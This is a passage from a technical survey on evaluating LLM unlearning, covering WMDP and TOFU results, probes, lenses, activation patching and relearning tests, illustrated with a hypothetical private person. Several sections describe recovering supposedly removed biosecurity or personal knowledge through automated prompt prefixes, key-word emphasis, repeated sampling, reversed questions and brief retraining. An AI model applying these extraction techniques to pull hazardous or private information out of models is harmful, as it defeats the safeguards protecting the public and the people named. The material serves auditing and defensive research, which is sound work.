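The best evidence that forgetting can extend beyond the examples in the forget set comes from the WMDP benchmark. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr 7B to unlearn biosecurity knowledge, once with the full forget set and once with a random 5% of it. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%.

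| Method | Before | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Negative preference optimization | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% |

Using 5% of the forget set worked about as well as using all of it, provided that training made more passes over the smaller set. With representation misdirection, even 1% was enough after more than 70 passes, compared with the usual single pass over the full set. Selecting the 5% by more sophisticated criteria brought little improvement. These results suggest that not every fact needs its own example, since otherwise leaving out 95% of the text should have left the model's answers to most of the questions unchanged.

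The knowledge itself probably did not disappear. Pal and colleagues had another model pick out the words in the 5% sample most relevant to biosecurity, then unlearned on those words alone. This achieved most of the effect, although a string of keywords states hardly any facts. The unlearned models seem to have learned to respond incoherently to certain vocabulary. Given the start of a passage about bacteria in urine cultures, an ordinary medical topic, they continued it with gibberish.

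A model that reacts to vocabulary in this way will also fail questions about facts nobody listed, as long as the questions contain the right words, but it may still contain those facts. Pal and colleagues recovered more than half of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, by running an automated search for text to put in front of the questions. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 52.3% for the model unlearned on the full set, and from 28.0% to 48.7% for the one unlearned on 5%.

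Suppression can also extend to harmless knowledge in the same field. Zhu and colleagues used representation rerouting to unlearn a machine-written cybersecurity textbook from Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 23.9% on the hazardous questions, and from 66.0% to 33.7% on ordinary exam questions about computer security. Accuracy on the broader MMLU test, which includes those exam questions, fell only from 59.6% to 57.4%, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have missed most of the damage.

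These side effects depend heavily on the choice of text. For biosecurity, Zhu and colleagues compared the experts' collection with passages that GPT-4o-mini had selected from general training corpora. With the experts' text, Mistral's accuracy fell to 28.0% on the hazardous questions and only from 72.9% to 69.7% in college biology. With the selected passages, it fell only to 37.5% on the hazardous questions but to 25.0% in college biology, which is no better than guessing.

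Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured in finer steps how far unlearning spreads to related topics. They identified the topics behind the WMDP biosecurity questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each, and had a language model write five questions about every article. For the topic "2001 anthrax attacks", the nearest articles include one on anthrax weaponization and one on the bacterium that causes anthrax. They then tested versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all the methods the drop shrank with distance.

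However, accuracy fell much less on questions based on the closest Wikipedia articles than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. But the usual WMDP forget set consists of scientific articles, not the test questions, and accuracy may have fallen less on the Wikipedia questions because they concern better-known facts that are harder to suppress. Either way, a low WMDP score doesn't show that a model has lost closely related knowledge.

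### Lost neighbours and surviving targets

An omitted fact that seems to have disappeared may only be harder to recall when the question is asked in one direction. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. They asked about each fact directly (such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart) and in reverse (which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff). They counted a fact as known if any of several wordings brought it out.

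They first unlearned the facts with questions from an earlier dataset. Negative preference optimization cut the share of facts recovered by direct questions from 92% to 16%, but reversed questions still recovered 92%, compared with 100% before. Accuracy on other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to 16%. After representation misdirection, reversed questions still recovered every fact about the disaster, while accuracy on the other facts about the shuttle fell to zero. Most of the unlearned models also failed a question about which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

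Unlearning therefore affected facts that nobody wanted to remove, while the facts it was meant to remove could still be recovered by reversing the question. The same could happen with Anna Weber's address. The model might no longer give the address when asked about her by name, but still name her when asked who lived on that street. An auditor who asked only the first question would think that forgetting had spread to the address.

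Peleg and colleagues then used their own training set, which includes reversed questions and many nearby facts the model should keep. With negative preference optimization, reversed questions no longer brought out any of the facts. With gradient difference, the model's average accuracy on everything it should keep was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% after training on the earlier dataset and 51.1% before unlearning. With representation misdirection, reversed questions still brought out 96% of the facts.

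Refusal training can make forgetting appear to spread to everything the model knows. Kim and colleagues applied it without a retain set to the complete list of facts about the 20 TOFU authors. Word overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.020 for those authors, but also to 0.021 for the authors the model should have kept and 0.017 for general facts about the world. The average probability of the correct answers was still 0.665 for the authors to forget and 0.684 for those to keep. Almost any fact left out of the forget set would have seemed forgotten when tested with ordinary questions, because the model had practically stopped answering them.

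### Requests to forget what the model never learned

To avoid omissions, an auditor might add every plausible detail to the forget set, such as all the streets where Anna Weber could have lived. But as described earlier, adding five never-learned pairs per author damaged what the model knew about other authors, with almost no gain in forgetting.

The omitted facts also ended with a lower probability, 0.382 instead of 0.624. The wider list lowered it only by damaging everything to a similar degree, so the list would look like an improvement if judged by those facts alone. The average probability of correct answers about real authors also fell, from 0.063 to 0.004. Word overlap for these authors fell only from 0.776 to 0.750, so the model's answers still contained most of the right words.

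Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in forget sets like those an auditor might build. They compared every entry with the facts the model had learned about the 20 authors. For entries that matched none of these facts, they measured the similarity between the direction that raises the loss on those entries and the direction that raises the loss on other authors. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

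| Forget set | Entries without a match | Agreement with other authors' direction | Rise in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The damage increases with the share of unmatched entries, and a 3.53 rise in loss is very large compared with a starting loss of 0.45. But the strict matching rule counts some correct but partial facts as unmatched, so the shares overstate how much the model had never learned. The three sets also differ in length and wording. The controlled experiment with five added pairs is therefore better evidence that never-learned entries cause the damage.

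A retain set seems to prevent much of this harm. With the free-recall set, word overlap for the authors to keep was 0.784 after gradient ascent and 0.882 after gradient difference, which adds a retain set. But gradient difference also removed little, leaving an overlap of 0.860 for the authors to forget. With the CONFS sets, it is unclear whether filtering out doubtful answers still helps once there is a retain set. Under gradient difference, the filter lowered the probability of correct answers about the authors to keep from 0.892 to 0.781, but raised word overlap from 0.799 to 0.833.

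### What decides how far forgetting spreads

How far unlearning reaches beyond the forget set depends most on the type of request. Texts about biosecurity share a specialist vocabulary, so an unlearning method can suppress the whole field by making the model react to a few hundred words. Pal and colleagues suspect that a small sample works because the examples are so strongly correlated, and that the effect might shrink considerably if they were independent. Anna Weber's employer, birthday and former address are much closer to independent, with little in common except her name. A model that reacts to her name may still give the address when a question mentions the street instead.

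The losses also depend heavily on the unlearning method. In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance after Erasure of Language Memory, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, while gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. For the two methods they tested on several models, the pattern of losses was nearly identical across models. Published results on one model can therefore give a rough idea of either method's side effects on another.

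Closely connected facts are more likely to be forgotten together, but the effect is weak and depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they were linked to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, better-connected facts were less likely to survive. This pattern held in all eight combinations of subject and model, but the average correlations were only −0.14 to −0.25, so connectedness accounted for roughly 2 to 6% of the variation. The paper's explanation is that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so each update damages them again. Under another unlearning method, well-connected facts remained more likely to survive.

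It is safer to include a target's supporting facts in the forget set than to rely on unlearning to reach them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples each, one with only the target facts and one that also included supporting facts. On the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the set with supporting facts scored higher on unlearning effectiveness under all five methods. The largest gain, from 0.716 to 0.883, came with a version of negative preference optimization. If forgetting readily spread from a target to its supporting facts, adding them should have made little difference. However, models trained to forget the set with supporting facts also kept less of the nearby knowledge under every method.

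When the forget set is about a private person, it is safest to assume that an omitted fact survives. An auditor with access to the weights can test this in a trial run by omitting ten facts that the model is known to hold. After unlearning, they can ask direct and reversed questions about those facts and about similar facts concerning unrelated people. If the model's recall of both groups has declined by the same amount, unlearning has not specifically reached the omitted facts. The auditor should then add the ten facts to the forget set and start again from the original model.

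## Checking the unlearned model by its outputs and its internal states

Suppose that after unlearning, the model no longer gives Anna Weber's former address when asked. The address may have been removed or only suppressed. To find out which, an auditor can question the model in other ways and, with access to the weights, examine its internal states.

### Test questions from a separate source

Test questions should not come from the prompts that produced the forget set, because they would miss any facts the forget set missed. They should also be worded differently from the forget set, since the model may still answer a reworded question.

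*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) deals with the second problem by having three language models write paraphrases for the test and keeping them separate from the training paraphrases. It also warns that some TOFU questions need only a yes or a no, which a model can easily guess. *Cascade* (2026) tests each of 400 TOFU facts with 11 prompts: the original question, a paraphrase, three indirect questions, three that supply clues or leave blanks, and three explicit requests for the information. It averages the results over these five types of prompt. An average is the wrong summary for a private person's address, because one successful question reveals it. It is better to count any success, as Peleg and colleagues do.

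A question can also depend on a fact without asking for it. To answer "Which tram stops nearest to Anna Weber's old flat?", a model must first work out the address. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods, such multi-step questions recovered more unlearned knowledge than direct questions on most of the models it tested.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can affect whether a model seems to have lost the knowledge. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) looked at questions that unlearned image-and-text models got wrong in the original order. The models answered 25% of them correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the material. The 6% is a useful baseline for how often a model without the knowledge would pass the same test.

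### Rephrasings that gain probability

Automatic scores can indicate that unlearning succeeded while the model still states the fact. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Llama 3.2 1B which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The reference answer is a long sentence saying that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After negative preference optimization, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the reference answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between the model's reply and that answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20.

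The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. The increase doesn't spread evenly. A model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ and converts the scores to probabilities $p_v$. If we ignore effects that pass through shared weights, one step of gradient ascent on a target token $a$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_a = -\eta\,(1 - p_a), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq a,$$

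where $\eta$ is the step size. An alternative with a probability of 0.08 therefore gains 40 times as much as one with a probability of 0.002. The likeliest alternatives to a remembered answer are often other ways of saying the same thing.

Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. They sampled answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had another language model judge how close they were in meaning to the stored answers. The most probable fifth were the closest. At first, both gradient ascent and negative preference optimization made these answers more probable. They stayed probable under negative preference optimization, but gradient ascent eventually suppressed them along with everything else. One model unlearned by gradient ascent answered a question by repeating the word "always", and all three automatic scores for remaining knowledge were a perfect zero.

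The example about English is weak on its own, since a model with no information about the author might also answer English. The comparison with a retrained model is more convincing, because the retrained model's answers were clearly further in meaning from the stored answers than those given after negative preference optimization. An auditor should therefore have a person or a second model judge whether each reply states the fact and whether it makes sense.

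### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks take a single answer, built from the most probable token at each step. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead measure the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ randomly sampled answers. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and $c$ out of $n$ samples reveal it, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

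If 4 of 200 answers contain Anna Weber's address, the chance of seeing it is 2% for someone who asks once and 79% for someone who asks 64 times.

The table shows results on TOFU for Llama 3.2 1B, with a second model judging whether an answer implies the true one.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
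| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet its score reaches 0.622 after 128 answers, presumably through guesses, inferences and generous marking. An unlearned model's score is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's. With negative preference optimization, the unlearned model scores 0.123 higher than the retrained model after 128 answers and 0.037 higher after one.

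One of their own examples shows the same problem. A news article reported that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would become route 669. In 64 attempts, all three unlearned models shown gave 669 at least once, but so did the retrained model.

The proposed method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. A model unlearned with RULE scores 0.041, far below a model that never had the knowledge. The unlearned model seems to have learned to avoid the right answers, including those it could have reached by guessing.

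The sampling settings also affect the result. A setting called top-p limits the choice at each step to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with the number of sampled answers when this total was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but it grew quickly when the total was 1, even at a low temperature. An auditor should therefore sample from the full range of tokens.

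Nobody has a retrained model to compare against in Anna Weber's case, but the auditor can ask the same question about invented people from the same city. If her true street appears in eight of 200 answers about her and in none of several thousand answers about the invented people, the model is unlikely to be guessing.

### Pointing the model to key words

Repeated sampling leaves the question unchanged. A small addition to it can work better. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, first measured how much each token $x_i$ of a question $x$ contributes to an answer $y$:

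$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y),$$

where $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and $x \setminus \{x_i\}$ is the question without that token. The tokens with the largest contributions are the key words.

They then compared the key words before and after unlearning. On questions about news articles, the key words stayed largely the same for 69.6% of the questions that models still answered correctly, but for only 35.4% of those they now got wrong. This suggested that unlearning had weakened the link between certain words and the answer. To restore this link, they added a sentence such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern" to the question. The table shows the share of forgotten answers that this recovered, averaged over six unlearning methods.

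| Subject | Repeated sampling | Emphasis on key words |
|---|---|---|
| News | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| Biosecurity (WMDP) | 31.3% | 54.4% |

The recovered answers were the model's first choice, not rare samples, so much of this knowledge was easy to elicit. But the method tries different combinations of key words, which gives it several attempts at each question. With four options per question, as in WMDP, this can produce many correct answers by luck. Testing a retrained model on the same prompts would show how many were due to luck, but the comparison doesn't include one.

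Zhang and colleagues use the original model and the questions it answered correctly to find the key words. An auditor has that model and can do the same for every fact on Anna Weber's list. A stranger would have to guess which words to emphasize, although a short question has few to choose from.

### Thinking and added context

If a model reasons before it answers, the auditor has to read its reasoning as well. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that the reasoning can still reveal sensitive information after the final answer no longer does. Forcing the model to start with an empty thinking segment didn't reliably prevent this in subjects such as biology. *R-TOFU* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten fact, with zero meaning no trace. Hints matter for an address, because a district and a nearby landmark may be enough to find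 it.

Text placed before the question can also get the model to state a fact it was trained to forget. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) varies the amount of text and the number of example questions with answers. The text comes from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. If general text on the subject is enough to recover the answer, the answer must have come from the model. If only text from the forget set works, the auditor has to check that the text didn't give the answer away.

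An unlearned model that fails even with helpful context may simply be damaged. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) put the correct answer in the prompt and then asked for it. After representation misdirection, models from the Gemma and Qwen families scored at most 0.05 out of 1. With an extra training term that preserved the use of supplied text, they scored at least 0.97. If a model can't repeat an address it has just read, its failure on other questions about the address is weak evidence of what remains in its weights. Supplying the answer is therefore a useful first check on any unlearned model.

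### Telling targeted forgetting from general damage

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text. Their main measure uses the weights. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, they calculate

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

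which is large if a small change in that weight strongly affects the loss $L$ on those texts. The *shift* is the overall change in these values after unlearning, as a percentage of their original size.

TRIAGE assigns each model to one of four classes. If the shifts on target, neighbouring and general text are all below 1.5%, unlearning had no effect. If the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two shifts, the damage is global. The remaining models count as partially localized if the shift was larger on target text than on neighbouring text, and otherwise as dominated by collateral damage.

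The table gives one example of each class for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. The last two columns show how far accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original level.

| Method | Class | Target shift | Neighbouring shift | General shift | Target accuracy loss | Neighbouring accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | No effect | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Representation misdirection | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
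| Negative preference optimization | Collateral | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Global damage | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the target more than any other method in the table, so an auditor who tested only the target would have ranked it first. But it damaged neighbouring knowledge just as badly.

Measurement error makes some of the classifications uncertain. Representation misdirection was the only one of 12 methods in the partially localized class, and its target shift exceeded the neighbouring shift by one percentage point, less than the 1.19-point margin of error on the neighbouring shift alone. For gradient ascent, the margin on the general shift was 16.1 points, larger than the shift itself. The internal measure also doesn't match the accuracy results. Negative preference optimization changed the model's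 sensitivity to neighbouring text more than to the target, yet accuracy fell more on the target. Across the 12 methods, the gap between target and neighbouring shifts had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a shift doesn't prove that knowledge was removed.

The same method could also fall into different classes on different models. Representation misdirection had no effect on Qwen3 32B and caused mainly collateral damage on Zephyr 7B. On TOFU, most methods produced shifts close to zero on the Llama and Zephyr models, so a correct removal of a few facts may look the same as no removal. In Anna Weber's case, the three groups of questions are therefore more useful than the shifts. The auditor can ask about her, about her colleagues and home town, and about unrelated subjects. If accuracy falls equally in all three groups,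 the model has deteriorated overall, and the test cannot show whether it has forgotten her.

### How a linear probe works

A probe tests whether a fact is readable from the model's internal states, even if no question brings it out. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Pair each question with one correct answer and one wrong answer.
2. Run the question and each answer through the model, and record the list of numbers $h$ that every layer produces at the last token.
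3. For each layer, train a classifier that estimates the probability of a correct answer as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
4. Choose the best layer on a separate set of questions, then test the probe on new ones.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. A high score shows that the classifier can separate correct from wrong answers using a weighted sum of the numbers in one state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

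The probe may have learned the fact from its training examples. If they include "Anna Weber lived in Graz" with the label "correct", the probe can pass a later test by recognizing that combination of words. The standard control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang, trains an identical probe on the same states with random labels. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, accuracy alone reflects both what the states contain and what the probe can learn. *Selectivity*, the real score minus the control score, separates the two.

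The data for this control must be split carefully. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a control probe can do well by memorizing words that appear in both the training and test items, and removes the overlap for this reason. In a well-designed test, control probes can score much lower than real ones. On a task with two equally likely answers, the control probes in *Refit the Probe* (2026) scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

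The auditor should train the probe on facts about other people and test it only on facts about Anna Weber, so that it can't learn her address in training. The invented alternatives should have the same form as the true address, because otherwise the probe may detect a difference in style. *Excess Separability* checks for this with a second control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences alone.

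A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. One common test removes the direction $w$ from the states and checks whether the model's output changes. A change shows that the direction matters to the output, but if there is none, the model may still be using the same information from another direction. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test", and the remedy in its title is to train a new probe after the removal. Activation patching, described below, tests more directly whether a model can use what the states contain.

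### When a probe finds nothing

A negative result is much weaker evidence because, according to *Excess Separability*, it shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property at the chosen point. The fact might be readable at another layer or token, after a different question, or by a nonlinear classifier. A more flexible probe could catch some of these cases, but it could also compute more from the input alone, so it needs stricter controls.

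Unlearning may also have moved the information. A probe trained on the original model detects the information along a particular direction in the internal states, so it can miss the information after a small change to those states. The auditor should therefore train a new probe on the unlearned model, using facts that the model was meant to keep.

Evaluators need to run the same test on the original model first. If the probe can't find Anna Weber's address before unlearning, its failure to find it afterwards is no evidence that the address was removed. Even if the probe works on the original model, the results support only a limited claim, such as that it found 12 of her 15 listed details before unlearning and none afterwards.

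### Measuring what the two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use probes on both models at once. For each text, a label $Y$ records whether it belongs to the forget set. $B$ is the original model's internal state for that text, and $U$ is the unlearned model's state. The information that each state carries about the label, measured in bits, splits into a unique part and a shared part:

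$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only } B} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only } U} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

They call $I_{\text{only } B}$ unlearned knowledge and $I_{\text{shared}}$ residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they train one linear probe on each model and require the two to make the same predictions. The result is a lower bound, so a high value is stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a low value is that it has been removed.

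On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after negative preference optimization and 0.08 after representation misdirection. The maximum would be 1 bit with equal numbers of texts inside and outside the forget set. A retrained model had 0.002 bits, which suggests that obvious differences between the two groups of texts didn't produce the other values.

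Models with more residual knowledge were also easier to attack. Across three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that train the model further, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a strong membership test. For an attack that removes a direction from the internal states, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.56 for residual knowledge and 0.24 to 0.44 for the membership test.

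However, the label only records whether a text is in the forget set, not which facts it contains. A model's state could mark a question as being about Anna Weber without containing her address. Unlearning might even create such a mark, because it trains the model to treat these texts differently. Requiring the two probes to agree doesn't fully rule this out, since both could identify the same texts for different reasons. The audit can indicate that an unlearned model still distinguishes the target from other material, but it can't show which facts remain in the model.

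### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A lens translates an internal state into words from the model's vocabulary, usually without any training on the target facts. This avoids the risk that a classifier has learned the answer.

The logit lens is the simplest version. At the end of normal processing, a model rescales its final state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same operation to the state $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

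$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

If "Graz" ranks near the top halfway through a question about Anna Weber, the state probably contains something that favours Graz.

The logit lens works only if early and late layers represent information in a similar way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports earlier findings that it is unreliable in early layers, is biased toward certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models. The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But it tends to show the final answer and miss the steps before it, which is a serious drawback when the auditor is looking for information the model doesn't output.

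The Jacobian lens measures how each layer affects later ones:

1. Run ordinary text through the model.
2. Calculate how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ would change the states of a later layer, at the same token and at those that follow.
3. Average these effects over many texts and positions to get a matrix $J_\ell$.
4. Multiply the state to be examined by this matrix, then apply the output matrix as before.

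The scores are then

$$W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over ordinary text, it is only an approximation for any particular question. Each score is for a single token, so the lens can show "Graz" or part of a name much more easily than a full street address.

### J-Access

The audit of 398 unlearned models described earlier used this lens, and Song and colleagues call its measure J-Access. Among the prompts to which the unlearned model doesn't respond with the author's name, let $A$ be the share on which the lens finds it. The score is

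$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Suppose the lens finds the name on 60% of prompts in the original model, 10% in the reference model and 40% in the unlearned one. The score is then 0.6, so unlearning has closed 40% of the gap between the original and reference models. The score includes the reference level because the lens searches several layers and positions, and a common name will sometimes appear by chance.

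The results varied greatly between methods.

| Method | Above reference | Significantly above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, simplest form | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Representation misdirection | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| Training on alternative answers (AltPO) | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| Simplified negative preference optimization | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
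| Refusal preferred to the true answer | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| Negative preference optimization | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| **All models** | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

Scores also varied with the settings, from 0.05 to 0.59 for models unlearned with representation misdirection and over a similar range for gradient difference. This may help explain why the information-decomposition audit ranks the methods so differently. Goel and colleagues found the least residual knowledge after representation misdirection, which has one of the highest medians here. The two audits also measure different things, membership in one and names in the other. Neither ranking can replace a test of the particular model a developer wants to release.

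Three controls support the measurements. The signal was absent for similar invented people that the models had never seen, and it was stronger for the target names than for matched decoy names. It also remained stable when Song and colleagues recalculated the lens on the unlearned models. Decoys are useful in Anna Weber's case, where there is no reference model, because an auditor can compare how often the lens finds her name with how often it finds equally common names.

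J-Access also partly predicted which models would recover. Song and colleagues briefly retrained a selection of the unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher J-Access scores needed fewer training steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The scores correlated less strongly, at 0.35, with how far the share of facts that returned exceeded the share in a reference model given the same training. Adjusting for the models' results on ordinary tests of forgetting and general ability barely changed this second correlation, to 0.33.

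Comparisons within each method gave a stronger correlation of 0.45, which rose to 0.71 when the lens covered words from the answers as well as names. J-Access therefore does more than identify weak methods. But the correlation was just 0.18 among models that had passed the output test for forgetting, which are the models for which an auditor most needs a second test.

None of the measures Song and colleagues tested was useful for predicting which single facts would return after retraining. They measured how often a fact that returned had a higher score than one that didn't, where chance is 0.5. J-Access reached 0.504 to 0.555, depending on the version. The probability of the correct answer before retraining did slightly better, at 0.582.

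They suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts instead of erasing each one. A little training on any of those facts could then reopen the route for the rest, and which ones returned would depend mostly on that training. If so, a high score indicates that the whole removal is fragile, but Anna Weber's address could still be in the model even when the score is low. The score also stopped being a reliable sign of deletion once Song and colleagues trained models to lower it.

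### Activation patching

Probes and lenses read a state. Activation patching puts it into another model to find out whether that model can use it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, do this in two stages with the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model:

1. Give the original model a question with its true answer, and record the log-probability of the answer's key words.
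2. Run the same text through the reference model, copy its states at one layer into the original model, and measure how far the log-probability falls.
3. Repeat this with states from the unlearned model.
4. Divide the second fall by the first, limiting the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the log-probability of "Graz" is −0.1 in the original model. With the reference model's state at layer 15 it drops to −4.1, and with the unlearned model's state to −1.1. The falls are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 0.25. The original model can still get most of what it needs from the unlearned model's state. The Unlearning Depth Score is a weighted average of these ratios,

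$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}} \, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}},$$

where $r_\ell$ is the ratio at layer $\ell$ and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ is the fall that the reference model's state causes. Layers with almost no fall don't count. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it has been erased to the reference level.

On Llama 3.2 1B, UDS rose as expected with the share of target facts left out of a model's training, from 0.153 at 10% to 0.496 at 50% and 1.000 at 100%. Lee, Kim and Jo also compared 20 measures on 30 models trained with the target facts and 30 trained without them. Given one randomly chosen model of each kind, UDS ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the truth ratio, 92.7% for the logit lens and 72.2% for word overlap between answers.

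Song and colleagues found that UDS and J-Access largely agree. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.72, which is negative because a high UDS means more erasure and a high J-Access means less. Since one method decodes words and the other tests whether a model can use the states, their agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method.

Patching tests only whether the original model's later layers can recover the fact from the unlearned model's internal states. Even if they can, the unlearned model may be unable to state the fact, because unlearning may have disabled its own later layers. Conversely, a method that scrambles the states can earn a high score if the original model can't interpret them, even if some other readout could.

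The main obstacle to using this method for Anna Weber is the need for a reference model. An auditor could instead take the baseline states from the same question about an invented person, then check whether the method clearly detects Weber's known details in the original model. This would be a rough substitute, because the two questions differ in the name as well as in what the model knows. It would also work only for details the auditor already has, since every step needs the true answer.

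## The relearning test

Unlike the checks described so far, a *relearning test* changes the unlearned model. An auditor trains it briefly on some of the facts it was supposed to lose and checks whether others come back. J-Access partly predicts the outcome, but the auditor has to do the training to find out how much a particular model recovers. The test matters most for models with public weights, because some people will train them further for reasons unrelated to the removed facts.

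### The procedure

The full test has five steps:

1. Take facts that the original model knows and that unlearning was meant to remove, and split them at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train the unlearned model briefly on the training part.
3. Ask it about the held-out facts.
4. Give a reference model the same training and ask it the same questions.
5. Do the same with the original model.

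The test needs held-out facts because a model that states an address after training on it may have learned it again. It also needs a reference model, because training on some facts can improve answers about others even when a model has no stored knowledge of them. The training shows the model what kind of answer to give and makes it less likely to refuse. It can also supply clues. For example, a model trained on the fact that someone works in Graz can infer that the person probably lives nearby.

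Suppose the original model answers 80% of the held-out questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 30%. After training on the other facts, the unlearned model scores 70% and the reference model 35%. The share of the lost knowledge that came back is

$$\frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}} = \frac{70 - 35}{80 - 35} \approx 78\%,$$

where each $A$ is a score on the held-out facts. The unlearned model's 30% does not appear in the formula, because a model can score badly by refusing to answer or by giving nonsense. Leaving out the reference model would give 70/80, or 88%. But by that calculation, the reference model would have "recovered" 35/80, or 44%, of knowledge it never had.

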